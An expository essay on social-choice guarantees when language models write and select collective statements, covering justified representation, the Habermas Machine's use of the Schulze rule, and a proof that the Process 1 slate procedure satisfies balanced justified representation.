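# Social-choice guarantees for language models that write and select collective statements

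## Voting rules, axioms and what changes when a model writes the options

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how a group can turn its members' separate views into one collective decision. It goes back to eighteenth-century France, where Jean-Charles de Borda and Nicolas de Condorcet defended rival ways of counting votes. It took its modern form in the twentieth century, when the economist Kenneth Arrow wrote down conditions that a good method should meet and asked which methods could meet them. For most of its history, the theory has dealt with options fixed in advance, such as the candidates for an office or the two sides of a referendum. With language models, the members of a group can each explain their views in their own words, and a model can draft a statement, or a short list of statements, on behalf of them all. With some adjustment, the theory can help assess whether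 such a draft treats the group fairly.

### Rules and the conditions on them

A voting rule is a function that returns a decision for every possible profile, where a profile is the record of how every participant voted. Different rules can pick different winners from the same votes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* gives an example in which 21 people rank four options. Option A wins if first places decide, because eight people rank it first, although the other thirteen all rank it last. Option C wins by Condorcet's test, because it beats each rival in a head-to-head vote. Option B wins by Borda's method, which gives an option one point for every rival that a voter ranks below it, with 44 points to C's 38.

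Three people voting yes or no can produce eight profiles (combinations of votes), and a voting rule assigns yes, no or a tie to each. By the counting method in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, even this small group has 3⁸ = 6,561 possible rules. Axioms, which are precise conditions that a rule must meet on every possible profile, narrow the choice. Anonymity requires the result to stay the same when two people swap ballots, which excludes dictatorships, where the result always follows one person's vote. Neutrality requires the result to reverse when every vote is reversed. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, for a choice between two options, majority rule is the only rule that satisfies anonymity, neutrality and positive responsiveness (a vote that moves towards an option never hurts it, and breaks a tie in its favour).

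Axioms can also conflict. Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that no method of combining rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking can meet all five of a set of conditions that each seem reasonable. So the claim that a procedure "satisfies an axiom" is informative only if readers know which axiom it satisfies and what the designer gave up to satisfy it.

### Approval ballots and justified representation

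Sometimes a group needs several winners. For example, an editor summarising a public consultation might print five statements that together reflect what people said. Such a short list is called a slate, and the simplest ballot for choosing one is the approval ballot, on which participants mark the statements they approve of. In *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences*, Lackner and Skowron (2020) point out that this takes far less effort than a full ranking, but does not show whether a participant opposes an unmarked statement or is indifferent to it.

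The obvious way to count approval ballots is to take the most-approved statements until the slate is full. If 51 per cent of participants approve the same statements, and there are enough of those to fill every place, the other 49 per cent get nothing. Aziz, Brill and colleagues (2014), in *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting*, proposed a minimum standard to rule this out. Let n be the number of participants and k the number of places on the slate. Each place then corresponds to n/k participants, and a coalition of that size has a claim to one of the places. A coalition here is any subset of the participants, whether or not its members know of each other. A slate satisfies justified representation (JR) if there is no coalition such that

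- it has at least n/k members,
- all its members approve some one statement in common, and
- none of them approves anything on the slate.

For example, a town library asks ten residents what it should change and has room to print five statements, so n/k = 10/5 = 2. The residents vote as follows.

| Statement | Approved by residents |
|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E (five versions of "open longer") | 1 to 7 |
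| F ("add a silent reading room") | 8 and 9 |
| G ("add a café") | 10 |

The slate A, B, C, D, E collects the most approvals but fails JR, because residents 8 and 9 both approve F and neither approves anything on the slate. Two people are enough to earn a place, so replacing E with F makes the slate satisfy JR. Resident 10 still approves nothing on the slate, but JR permits this because one person is only half the group size needed to earn a place.

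JR is a weak requirement. A slate made up of A, F, G and two statements that nobody approves would also pass, though it gives seven of the ten residents only one statement they like. Aziz and colleagues therefore defined a stronger version, extended justified representation. If a coalition has at least ℓ times n/k members who agree on ℓ statements, then at least one member must approve ℓ statements on the slate. Here n/k is two, so the seven residents are more than three times n/k, and one of them would have to approve three of the five printed statements. JR also guarantees nothing to a group even slightly smaller than n/k. In an example of Lackner and Skowron's, 66 people out of 100 approve a, b and c, another 33 approve only d, and one approves only e. With three places to fill, one could fairly object to the slate a, b, c, which leaves 34 people with nothing, but it satisfies JR because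 the 33 who agree on d fall just short of 100/3. Dong and Peters (2026), in *An Axiomatic Analysis of Proportionality Notions in Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting*, observe that researchers have proposed many stronger conditions and often choose among them without saying why.

JR is a weak requirement, and every group has a slate that meets it. Aziz and colleagues prove this by giving a rule that finds one. The rule picks the statement with the most approvals, sets aside everyone who approves it, and repeats with the remaining participants until the slate has k statements. If no participants remain before then, any statements can fill the remaining places. Suppose n/k people all approve some statement c but approve nothing on the slate. None of them would have been set aside, so c would have had at least n/k remaining supporters in every round. Each statement the rule picked must have had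 at least as many, so k rounds would have removed all n participants, including this coalition, which is a contradiction.

Checking a finished slate is just as easy, and doesn't require going through all the coalitions. For each statement off the slate, the checker counts the people who approve it but approve nothing on the slate. If any count reaches n/k, the slate fails.

### Why a test is not a proof

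The proof above assumes nothing about how people voted, so it covers every group of every size, including those an experiment leaves untested. Reweighted approval voting, a rule that Sweden used briefly in the early 1900s, shows how much testing can miss. It also picks statements one at a time, but a participant's ballot drops to half weight once one of her approved statements is on the slate, to a third after two, and so on. The rule can still fail JR, although one would expect the reweighting to protect minorities. Aziz and colleagues constructed a profile with 1,199 participants, eleven statements and ten places in which it leaves out 120 people who all approve the same statement, just above the 119.9 that JR requires. Their statement gets 120 points and loses to rivals with 120.5. The paper also reports later work showing that the rule always satisfies JR for slates of up to five but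 can fail from six upwards, so a researcher who always tested it with five places would never have seen it fail, however many groups she tried.

A method can also do well in tests because the axiom is easy to satisfy. Boehmer, Glessen and Peters (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Proportionality in Approval-Based Multiwinner Elections*, cite an earlier simulation study in which, for most of the simulated elections, more than half of all possible slates satisfied even the extended version of JR. A rule that picked at random would have scored well there. Their own study, which included real votes on how to spend city budgets, found some elections in which the conditions ruled out most slates, and the share that passed could fluctuate as the number of places changed. A report that a method met an axiom in 95 per cent of trials is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often a random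 choice would have met it.

### Options nobody listed, and views nobody recorded

Everything so far takes the table of statements and approvals as given. An open question, such as what a city should do about its traffic, has no such table. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) identify two things that the classical theory lacks for such questions.

One problem is that voters can't choose an option nobody thought to include. The 2016 Brexit referendum offered only the status quo or a clean break, so an intermediate arrangement could not win, however many people might have preferred it. Online platforms such as Polis partly fix this by letting participants submit statements and vote on one another's. But someone still has to think of a statement that two opposed camps could both accept, and then submit it.

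The other is what people think of an option they have never seen. A ballot covers only the statements on it, so a newly written statement has no votes, and asking everyone to rate every new draft soon becomes impractical. Without some idea of how people would respond, a procedure has no basis for choosing which drafts to write. The easy JR check also stops being practical, because it goes through the statements one by one, and the universe of statements, meaning all those that could be chosen, including those nobody has written yet, is far too large for that.

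A language model can, though imperfectly, write statements that no participant thought of. It can also predict what a participant would make of a new statement from what she has written or how she rated other statements. The theory treats these two abilities as two kinds of query. A discriminative query asks how a participant rates or ranks given statements. The answer is often a utility, a number for how well a statement captures that participant's view. A model can answer this query, and so can the participant if she is still available. A generative query asks the model for a new statement, which can be a random sample or the best one by a stated objective, such as "the statement that the largest number of these forty people would approve".

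A classical voting rule takes the whole preference profile as input, whereas a query-based procedure starts with only the list of participants and the number of statements wanted. All its information about statements and preferences comes from the answers to its queries.

### A theorem and a measurement

Social choice theory relies on proofs, but nobody can yet prove much about what a language model will write. Fish and colleagues therefore split the work in two. They first prove that a procedure always satisfies the chosen axiom if its queries return perfect answers. Then they implement the queries with an actual model and measure how close its answers come to perfect. Most guarantees in this field have this two-part form. The theorem shows that if the model answers well enough, the outcome is fair in the stated sense for every group.

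Fish and colleagues count it as an advantage that the theorem's proof will still apply as models improve and give better answers. That seems right, but it leaves open what happens while the answers are good but not perfect. In a sequel, *Generative Social Choice*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) concede that the earlier guarantees no longer hold if the queries are not answered optimally.

In the library example, a single wrong prediction can hide a violation of JR. Ten residents and seven statements make 70 pairs. Suppose a model predicts 69 of them correctly, an accuracy of almost 99 per cent, but wrongly predicts that resident 9 would not approve of the reading room (F). On the predicted votes, only resident 8 wants F, one short of the required two, so the slate A, B, C, D, E passes the JR check, although it fails on the real votes. A low average error among a study's participants therefore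 does not rule out a mistake about a vote that a small coalition depends on. Applying a theorem to a real model requires either an error bound that holds for every participant and statement, or a proof that tolerates some errors.

### Three questions to ask of a guarantee

Whether a slate satisfies JR depends on which statements count as possible. Suppose no resident had thought of the reading room. The slate A, B, C, D, E then satisfies JR, because no two of the residents it leaves out agree on any listed statement. Once the reading-room statement, F, counts as possible, the same slate fails, although nobody's opinion has changed. A slate can therefore meet a guarantee against a fixed list because the list was poor. Fish and colleagues instead aim for guarantees against the whole universe of statements. So do Chooi and Gölz (2026) in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*. They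 look for a single statement that no coalition can veto, and their procedure learns about a practically infinite set of alternatives only through queries.

A voting axiom can be applied to ratings that participants stated or to ratings that a model predicted. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, note that in recent systems the language model writes the collective statements and also infers the ratings that decide between them. If it misreads a group of people, it may fail to write the statement they would want and also fail to detect their dissatisfaction. When an axiom holds for predicted ratings, how well it protects the actual participants depends on how accurate the predictions are. Stated ratings are better evidence, but they are not neutral either. Revel and Pénigaud stress that how people are asked for their preferences helps to shape those preferences.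 Partly for that reason, they favor using these outputs to help a public understand itself and warn against making them binding.

**What does the proof assume about the model?** A proof may require exact queries, which return perfect answers, or approximate ones, whose errors stay within stated bounds. Or it may only need the model to draw random statements from some fixed source. Researchers can test the answer to a discriminative query by showing the participant the statement and comparing her rating with the prediction. The assumption that a model returns the best of all possible statements is much harder to test. Finding a better statement would refute it, but no experiment can confirm it, because nobody can check every statement the model might have written.

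## The Habermas Machine: a voting rule inside a text generator

The Habermas Machine, which a team led from Google DeepMind described in *Science* in October 2024, is the best-known system in which a model writes the options and a voting rule chooses among them. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will come to agree. The evidence for the machine is experimental, and it has no fairness theorem. But it uses the Schulze rule, which satisfies several well-known axioms in ordinary elections. It is less clear how much those axioms guarantee when a model writes the options and also predicts most of the ballots.

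### From five opinions to one statement

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built the machine from two language models. One writes draft statements. The other, a personalised reward model, reads what a participant has written and predicts how much she would agree with a given draft. A group, usually of five people, takes a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16 and goes through these steps:

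1. Each member spends five minutes writing a short opinion in private.
2. The writing model produces sixteen drafts of a group statement from these opinions.
3. The reward model predicts how each member would rank the sixteen drafts, and the Schulze rule picks a winner from the predicted rankings. This is the simulated election.
4. The machine repeats steps 2 and 3 to produce several winners, four in Chooi and Gölz's account. The members rank these themselves, and the Schulze rule picks one from their real rankings.
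5. Each member writes a private critique of that statement. The machine uses the critiques to produce revised statements in the same way, and the members rank those too.
6. The members say whether they prefer the winning initial statement or the winning revised one.

The members never talk to one another. The machine works like a mediator who sees each party alone and then proposes a text. The researchers trained the reward model on rankings from earlier participants, broken down into pairs ("this person preferred draft 3 to draft 1"). The model learned to score each draft so that the wider the gap between two scores, the more likely the person is to prefer the higher-scoring draft.

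### What the 2024 experiments found

The experiments involved 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom. In one experiment, a randomly chosen member of each of 75 six-person groups acted as mediator. The mediators received training and would earn a bonus for each statement that the group preferred to the machine's. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time. The mediators were not professionals, and this comparison had no critique stage.

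Members' critiques helped improve the statements. In three further sets of groups, members chose the revised statement over the initial one 64 to 68 per cent of the time. People might favour whatever they see last, so the researchers also had members compare statements written with and without access to their critiques. Members ranked those written with access higher.

Groups also became less divided. The gap between the percentages of a group agreeing and disagreeing with a position grew by about eight percentage points on average. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. Groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions showed no such change. A virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, chosen to be representative of the UK population, gave similar results. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) add in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic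 Deliberation?* that the simulated election was the component most responsible for the high endorsement.

Some people object to agreement as a goal, because disagreement is a normal part of politics and a single agreed text can hide it. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can report a range of views, and that members may endorse it as the outcome of a fair process without sharing all of it. Their survey gives this some support. Participants reported no change in their own view in 60.3 per cent of rounds, yet in 66.6 per cent they said the final group statement expressed their current perspective better than their original opinion did. Revel and Pénigaud point out that one could also prompt the machine to describe where a group disagrees. Another objection is that deliberation is for more than producing a good text. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation*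 argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of democratic participation, and the machine's private exchanges leave little room for that. This objection seems stronger when an official might treat the statement as a decision than when the statement opens a further discussion.

### How the Schulze rule picks a winner

For each pair of statements, the Schulze rule counts how many people rank one above the other. It then compares chains of victories, in which each statement beats the next. A chain's strength is the number of votes behind its narrowest victory. Statement X beats statement Y overall if the strongest chain from X to Y is stronger than the strongest chain from Y to X. A statement wins if no other beats it overall, although ties are possible.

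For example, nine neighbours discuss a busy road. The drafts are A (close it to through traffic), B (lower the speed limit) and C (leave it as it is).

| Number of people | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

A beats B by 7 to 2, B beats C by 6 to 3, and C beats A by 5 to 4, so the majorities run in a circle. The chain from A through B to C has a strength of 6, the smaller of 7 and 6. C's direct victory over A has a strength of only 5, so A beats C overall. A also beats B overall, since its direct victory has a strength of 7 and the chain from B through C to A has a strength of 5. A therefore wins, and the rule in effect sets aside the weakest majority in the circle, C's victory over A.

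### Three axioms, and why the designers wanted one of them

**Condorcet consistency** requires that a statement win if it beats every other statement head to head. The Schulze rule satisfies this because no chain of victories can end at a statement that never loses.

The **mutual majority criterion** requires that if more than half of the participants rank every statement in some set above every statement outside it, the winner comes from that set. The Schulze rule satisfies this too, since no outside statement beats one in the set and so no chain of wins leads from outside into it. In a group of five, if three people rank all the drafts that favour votes at 16 above the rest, one of those drafts wins, however strongly the other two object.

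**Clone-proofness**, also called independence of clones, is about near-duplicates. Statements are clones if every participant ranks them with no other statement in between. A rule is clone-proof if adding or removing a clone can't change which of the other statements wins, or whether one of the clones wins. The Schulze rule is clone-proof because clones have identical results against every other statement, so a chain that passes through several clones can skip all but one without becoming weaker.

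Tessler and colleagues wanted this property so that similar drafts would not split the vote. Sixteen drafts written by one model from the same five opinions are likely to overlap. Suppose three members favour a compromise, two favour a rival draft, and the compromise appears in three wordings. If only first choices count and each of the three supporters picks a different wording, the rival wins with two votes, although a majority ranks it last. *habermas machine*, a LessWrong explainer that draws on the study's supplement, gives robustness to strategic voting as a second reason.

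Borda's method fails in the opposite direction, by rewarding duplicates. Suppose three people prefer A to B and two prefer B to A, so A wins by three points to two. Now suppose the model writes B's idea a second time, as a draft B′ that everyone ranks just below B. B gets one point from each of the first three people and two from each of the others, for a total of seven. A gets two points from each of its three supporters, for a total of six, so B now wins.

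### Drafts that never reach the ballot

All three axioms, like JR on a fixed list, cover only the statements on the ballot, so they can hold even if the model never writes a draft that all five members would have preferred. Tessler and colleagues write in the 2026 paper that the original study had no special mechanism to make the drafts diverse or representative, beyond blocking exact duplicates. They suggest that the drafts should reflect the spread of opinion in the group and also offer different compromises.

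Holding two rounds of elections also loses clone-proofness, even though each election is clone-proof on its own. If every prediction is right, Condorcet consistency and the mutual majority criterion do carry over to all 64 drafts (four batches of sixteen). For example, a draft that beats all the others will win its batch and then the final. The road example shows how clone-proofness fails. Suppose one simulated election contains only A and another contains B and C. A and B reach the final, and A wins it by 7 to 2. If a copy of C is added to the first election, the copy beats A by 5 to 4, and B still beats C. B then beats the copy by 6 to 3 in the final, so adding a copy of a losing statement has changed the winner from A to B.

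### When the ballots are predictions

The simulated elections use predicted rankings, and some voting rules tolerate prediction errors better than others. Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, studied this for a non-profit that wanted to automate its choice of who receives each food donation. They modelled the preferences of donors, recipients, volunteers and employees from about 100 comparisons per person, and the models predicted about 90 per cent of comparisons correctly.

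They assumed that each predicted ranking varies at random around the person's true ranking. Its probability is proportional to φ^d, where d is the number of pairs of options in the wrong order and φ is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher for noisier predictions. Under this assumption, the model is more likely to swap two neighbouring options than two that are far apart.

Kahng and colleagues proved that Borda's method tolerates such errors. If one option's average Borda score is far enough above another's, the chance that the predictions reverse their order shrinks exponentially as the number of participants grows. They also proved that this tolerance does not extend to the family of rules that follow the majority order whenever the head-to-head results contain no cycle, which includes Schulze's. For any level of noise, there are large groups in which every majority is substantial but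 the predictions almost certainly reverse the order of some pair.

A simplified version of their construction shows why. Of 1,000 people ranking sixteen drafts, 520 put X first and Y second, and 480 put Y first and X last, so X beats Y in a head-to-head vote. Suppose the model swaps adjacent drafts in 10 per cent of rankings and never makes an error large enough to lift X from last place above Y. Then 52 of X's supporters appear to prefer Y, and Y wins the predicted vote by 532 to 468. A larger group would not help, because nearly all the errors favour Y. The errors make little difference to Borda's method, which picks Y even on the true rankings, by 14,480 points to 7,800, although a majority prefer X. Kahng and colleagues caution that their two results are not directly comparable, because the rules measure an option's lead in different ways.

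Their negative result is about large groups, whereas the Habermas Machine's groups have about five members. In a group that small, one wrong prediction can reverse a majority. Suppose three members narrowly prefer X to Y and two strongly prefer Y. If the model predicts each narrow preference correctly with 90 per cent probability, independently, it gets all three right only 73 per cent of the time (0.9³) and predicts the wrong majority the other 27 per cent. The members' own rankings in step 4 limit the damage, since an unpopular draft still has to win a real vote, but that vote can't bring back a better draft that the simulated election eliminated.

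Borda's method is robust to random prediction errors but rewards duplicates, while the Schulze rule handles exact duplicates but can be fragile when predictions are wrong. Duplicates and prediction errors are both likely when one model writes many similar drafts and another predicts how people would rank them.

Even the result for Borda's method assumes that predictions are equally noisy for everyone. Tessler and colleagues (2026) say that a fair system should predict rankings equally accurately for all members, and warn that a model may do worse for people from underrepresented groups or those who communicate most naturally in non-standard English. They suggest training on more varied data, accounting for the model's uncertainty when counting, asking members clarifying questions, and showing them their predicted rankings so they can correct mistakes. They also concede that designing the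 system to be fair is unlikely to guarantee this in any formal sense.

### Minority influence on average

The Schulze rule gives a minority little protection, but Tessler and colleagues found that minority opinions did influence the statements. They used a language model to turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured where the text lay on a line from "disagree" to "agree". They then used a regression to estimate the weights of majority and minority opinions in the group statements' positions. On average, minorities made up 29 per cent of a group's members, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements. After the critiques, the weight rose to 0.36, more than their share of the group.

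Chooi and Gölz object that this result holds only on average. If minorities had a weight of 0.58 in half of the groups and none in the other half, the average would still be 0.29. The regression also measures where a text lies between two positions, and a minority might find a text in the middle unacceptable. When outside raters compared the machine's statements with those of the human mediators, their ratings showed no statistically significant difference in whether the statements included the minority view.

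The minority's influence probably comes from other parts of the process. The writing model reads everyone's opinions and critiques, and some members of the majority may prefer a conciliatory draft. Neither is guaranteed for every group. But the voting rule is a separate component that designers can replace, and the 2026 paper suggests that a different rule could deliberately give minorities more weight. The paper describes an earlier version of the machine that combined predicted levels of agreement instead of rankings, using methods that ranged from counting everyone equally to considering only the most dissatisfied member. Such methods have to compare how strongly different people feel, which may reward participants who exaggerate.

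### Ninety-nine neutral statements and one insult

Chooi and Gölz argue that clone-proofness can work against common ground. Suppose a model writes a neutral summary 99 per cent of the time and otherwise insults a minority. A sample of 100 drafts contains 99 neutral statements and one insult. Everyone regards the neutral statements as interchangeable, but 51 per cent of the participants prefer the insult. If the ballot had only one neutral statement and the insult, the insult would win by 51 per cent to 49. Clone-proofness requires that adding the other 98 neutral statements not change the result, so the insult still wins.

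The Habermas Machine takes smaller samples, but it could have the same problem. If each draft has an independent 1 per cent chance of being insulting, the chance of at least one insulting draft among 64 is about 47 per cent. If three of a group's five members prefer that draft, and the model predicts this correctly, the draft would win the simulated election and then the members' own vote.

Chooi and Gölz would let the minority veto the insult because its members prefer almost everything else the model writes. In their simulations, the Schulze rule sometimes chose statements that did badly by this veto standard. They add that clone-proofness is brittle because it covers only statements that every participant ranks next to each other. They cite an election that Pierczynski and Szufa constructed, in which near-clones affect the Schulze result. Drafts with slightly different wording will often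 be near-clones, especially when the rankings come from an imperfect model.

The insult wins because a majority prefers it, not because the rule is clone-proof. Condorcet consistency alone would give the same result, and so would a simple count of first places, which is not clone-proof. Giving up clone-proofness while keeping majority rule would therefore not protect the minority. Clone-proofness stops the number of copies of a statement from affecting the result, and that number may reflect the model's tendencies more than the group's opinions.

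The case for this is clearer if the proportions are reversed, with 99 insulting drafts and one neutral one. Under Chooi and Gölz's standard, the 49 per cent who prefer the neutral draft could no longer veto the insults, because they like only 1 per cent of the model's output better. Chooi and Gölz accept that their approach needs a source of statements that participants broadly regard as fair. They suggest a model with no training beyond learning to predict text, a model trained to be neutral, or one that answers from the perspective of a randomly drawn participant.

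## A slate that represents groups in proportion to their size

A divided group may have no single statement that represents everyone's views fairly. It can instead publish a slate of statements that each represent a different part of the group and may contradict each other. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues observe that a slate can therefore give guarantees to minorities without each statement having to express common ground.

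Fish and colleagues designed a procedure that writes such a slate. They proved that it satisfies balanced justified representation (BJR), a stronger form of JR, as long as its queries are exact. They posted the first version of their paper in 2023, and the *Journal of the ACM* published it in 2026. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) described their procedure as the only method so far with verifiable guarantees of representation.

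### What the procedure can ask

The model has n participants, a slate with k places and a universe of statements U. The universe contains every well-formed statement on the topic and may be infinite. Each participant i has a utility uᵢ(x) for every statement x, whether or not anyone has written x yet. The utility measures how accurately and completely x captures her whole viewpoint. The procedure learns about statements and utilities only through two queries:

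- DISC(i, x), the discriminative query, returns uᵢ(x).
- GEN(S, r), the generative query, takes a set S of participants and a number r. It returns the statement whose r-th highest utility within S is greatest, and breaks ties arbitrarily.

For example, suppose four participants have these utilities for the only three statements in the universe.

| Participant | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
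| 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

If S contains all four participants, GEN(S, 1) returns B, because participant 1 gives it a 5 and nobody rates anything higher. GEN(S, 2) returns A, whose second-highest utility is 4, compared with 3 for B and 2 for C. GEN(S, 4) compares the lowest utilities, which are all 0, so it can return any of the three. A small r produces a statement that fits a few people closely, and a large r produces one that suits almost everyone at least a little. The query doesn't specify which r people the statement should suit, so the model has to choose them as well as write the text.

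### Balanced justified representation

BJR assigns participants to the statements on the slate in equal numbers. It then requires that there be no group, large enough to earn a place on the slate, whose members would all rate a single other statement at or above some level while all rating their assigned statements below it.

In symbols, a slate W satisfies BJR if there is a matching ω with two properties. The matching gives each participant i one statement ω(i) on the slate, and it gives each statement n/k participants, rounded up or down. And there is no coalition T, statement x in U and threshold θ such that

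- |T| ≥ n/k,
- uᵢ(x) ≥ θ for every i in T, and
- uᵢ(ω(i)) < θ for every i in T.

A coalition that meets all three conditions blocks the slate. The same matching has to withstand every possible coalition, so the organiser can't rearrange it to answer each objection separately.

When utilities are only 0 or 1, the only threshold that matters is 1, and the three conditions look much like those of JR, except that they depend on whether a participant approves the statement matched to her rather than any statement on the slate. On a longer rating scale, each threshold, such as "at least very good" or "at least excellent", turns the ratings into a set of approval ballots. BJR protects coalitions on all of these sets at once.

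Fish and colleagues match each participant to one statement and don't add up her utilities across the slate, because they treat a statement as a summary of an entire position. In their example, two participants share a slate with two places. Each has a tailored statement that she rates 3 and the other rates 0, and both rate two vaguer statements 2. If utilities are added, each participant gets 2 + 2 = 4 from the vague pair but only 3 + 0 = 3 from the tailored pair. Extended justified representation, in its usual generalisation to ratings, adds utilities this way and rejects the tailored pair. BJR accepts only the tailored pair. Here n/k is 1, so a participant matched to a vague statement could block the slate alone by pointing to her tailored one. Fish and colleagues argue that adding utilities would lead to vague, inoffensive statements that reveal little of the range of opinion.

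That argument depends on what the slate is for. The library's residents were listing changes they wanted, and a resident who wants both longer hours and a café gains from seeing both on the list, so adding up seems more natural there. Fish and colleagues accept that letting each statement cover one aspect of a viewpoint would also have been reasonable.

If statements didn't have to represent equal shares of the participants, one statement could represent many people while a few people had several. Suppose there are three participants and three places. Participants 1 and 2 approve the same statements, and participant 3 approves different ones. A slate with one statement for participants 1 and 2 and two for participant 3 satisfies JR, although it gives two-thirds of the participants a third of the places. Under BJR, each statement can represent only one person, so either participant 1 or participant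 2 must be assigned a statement she doesn't approve. Her objection alone is enough for the slate to fail BJR.

Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia give another example, in which nine people share an opinion and one holds the opposite. If the axiom did not require balance, a slate with two statements of equal length, one for each side, would pass, and a reader could easily conclude that opinion was evenly split. The idea of equal shares resembles a 1995 proposal by the political scientist Burt Monroe to divide voters into segments of equal size and give each its own representative.

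In the library example, the slate of A, F, G and two statements that nobody approves satisfied JR. It fails BJR because A can represent only two of the seven residents who want longer hours. The other five are assigned statements they don't approve, and any two of them can block the slate by pointing to B. The slate A, B, C, F, G satisfies BJR. A, B and C represent six of the seven, F represents residents 8 and 9, and G represents resident 10 and the remaining resident who wants longer hours. She doesn't approve of the café, but one person is too few to block the slate.

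By the same reasoning, when ballots are approval ballots and n/k is a whole number, a coalition of ℓ times n/k people who all approve some one statement gets at least ℓ places on the slate. If n/k or more of them were represented by statements they didn't approve, they could block the slate. More than (ℓ − 1) times n/k of them must therefore be represented by statements they do approve, and since each statement represents only n/k people, this takes at least ℓ statements. For example, such a coalition with 60 per cent of the participants gets at least three places out of five.

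Rounding can weaken this result. Fish and colleagues describe a case with six participants and four places. Here n/k is 1.5, so two of the statements represent two people each and the other two represent one each. Three participants, half of the group, all approve some statement. BJR still allows a slate on which any of the three approves only one of the four statements, and it is the same statement for all who approve one. That statement represents two of them. The third is represented by a statement she doesn't approve, but she can't block the slate alone.

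Equal shares can also make a slate repetitive. Fish and colleagues let a slate contain the same statement more than once, so if 60 per cent of participants hold identical views, three of the five statements could be identical. They also describe a version in which the statements must all differ and a coalition can block only with a statement that isn't already on the slate.

### How Process 1 builds the slate

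The procedure, which Fish and colleagues call Process 1, adds one statement at a time:

1. Let S be the set of participants who don't yet have a statement. At the start, S contains everyone and the slate is empty.
2. Ask GEN(S, ⌈n/k⌉), where ⌈n/k⌉ is n/k rounded up, and add the answer to the slate.
3. Use DISC to find how highly each participant in S rates the new statement. Match the n/k participants with the highest utilities to it, and remove them from S.
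4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the slate has k statements.

If n/k isn't a whole number, the earlier rounds each remove ⌈n/k⌉ people and the later ones ⌊n/k⌋ (n/k rounded down). With eleven participants and three places, the rounds remove four, four and three people. The last three are too few to form a blocking coalition by themselves, so any statement can fill the third place.

Process 1 makes few queries. With 100 participants and five places, it makes five generative queries and 100 + 80 + 60 + 40 + 20 = 300 discriminative ones. BJR covers every coalition of 20 or more participants, and checking them one by one would be infeasible, because 100 people have about 10³⁰ subsets.

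Process 1 is based on the rule that Aziz and colleagues used to show that JR is always achievable. Their rule sets aside everyone who approves the latest statement, whereas Process 1 sets aside only n/k people, so the remaining supporters of a popular view can still earn more places. Process 1 also resembles a step-by-step version of Monroe's method. That version chooses the statement and segment with the highest total satisfaction, while GEN chooses the statement that maximizes the utility of the segment's least satisfied member. The proof relies on this difference because a segment's total can be high even when one member's utility is very low.

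### Why no coalition can block the slate

Fish and colleagues prove (Theorem 2) that Process 1 always returns a slate that satisfies BJR if GEN and DISC are exact. The process runs in time polynomial in n and k. The proof matches each participant to the statement from the round that removed her. This matching is balanced because every round removes n/k people, rounded up or down.

Suppose some coalition T could block the slate with a statement x at threshold θ. T's size is a whole number and at least n/k, so it is at least ⌈n/k⌉. Process 1 eventually removes everyone, so there is a first round in which it removes a member of T. Call that member Maria and the statement from that round y.

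At the start of the round, all of T is still in S, so at least ⌈n/k⌉ people in S give x a utility of θ or more. The ⌈n/k⌉-th highest utility for x within S is therefore at least θ. GEN returned y when it could have returned x, so the ⌈n/k⌉-th highest utility for y within S is also at least θ.

At least ⌈n/k⌉ people in S therefore rate y at θ or higher. Process 1 removes at most ⌈n/k⌉ people, taking those who rate y highest, so everyone it removes in this round, including Maria, rates y at θ or higher. But y is Maria's matched statement, and every member of a blocking coalition must rate their matched statement below θ. This is a contradiction, so no coalition can block the slate.

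The theorem also shows that a slate satisfying BJR always exists, provided that GEN always has a best statement to return. GEN always has one if the rating scale has a fixed number of levels, even if the universe of statements is infinite.

### The example with four participants

In the table above, n = 4 and k = 2, so each statement on the slate represents two people. In the first round, Process 1 queries GEN for the statement whose second-highest utility is greatest. GEN returns A, and participants 1 and 2, who both rate it 4, leave S. In the second round, only participants 3 and 4 remain. The lower of their two utilities is 0 for A, 0 for B and 2 for C, so GEN returns C. The slate is A and C, and the participants' utilities for the statements that represent them are 4, 4, 2 and 2.

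To check BJR, we only need to consider people who would prefer another statement to their own. Nobody would gain from switching to A or C, but participants 1 and 3 would gain from B. Participant 1 would go from 4 to 5, so she can join a blocking coalition only at thresholds above 4 and up to 5. Participant 3 would go from 2 to 3, which limits him to thresholds above 2 and up to 3. These ranges don't overlap, and one person can't block alone, so the slate satisfies BJR.

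The result depends on comparing one person's ratings with another's. Fish and colleagues point out that Process 1 gives the same result if everyone's ratings change in the same order-preserving way, for example if a scale from 0 to 6 becomes one from 1 to 7. Changing only one person's ratings can change the result. Suppose participant 3 is a generous rater and doubles all his scores, so that B gets 6 and C gets 4. His ranking stays the same, but the second-highest utility for B is now 5, and Process 1 picks B first for participants 1 and 3. The remaining participants, 2 and 4, have no statement that they both rate above 0, so at least one of them ends up with a utility of 0.

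### A stronger axiom that can be impossible to satisfy

Participants 1 and 3 would both be better off with B than with their assigned statements, and two people are enough to earn a place on the slate. They might reasonably object that BJR allows this. A stronger axiom would drop the common threshold and let a coalition T block whenever there is a statement x that every member i strictly prefers to her assigned one, so that uᵢ(x) > uᵢ(ω(i)). Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia identify this as a version of an existing axiom called local stability.

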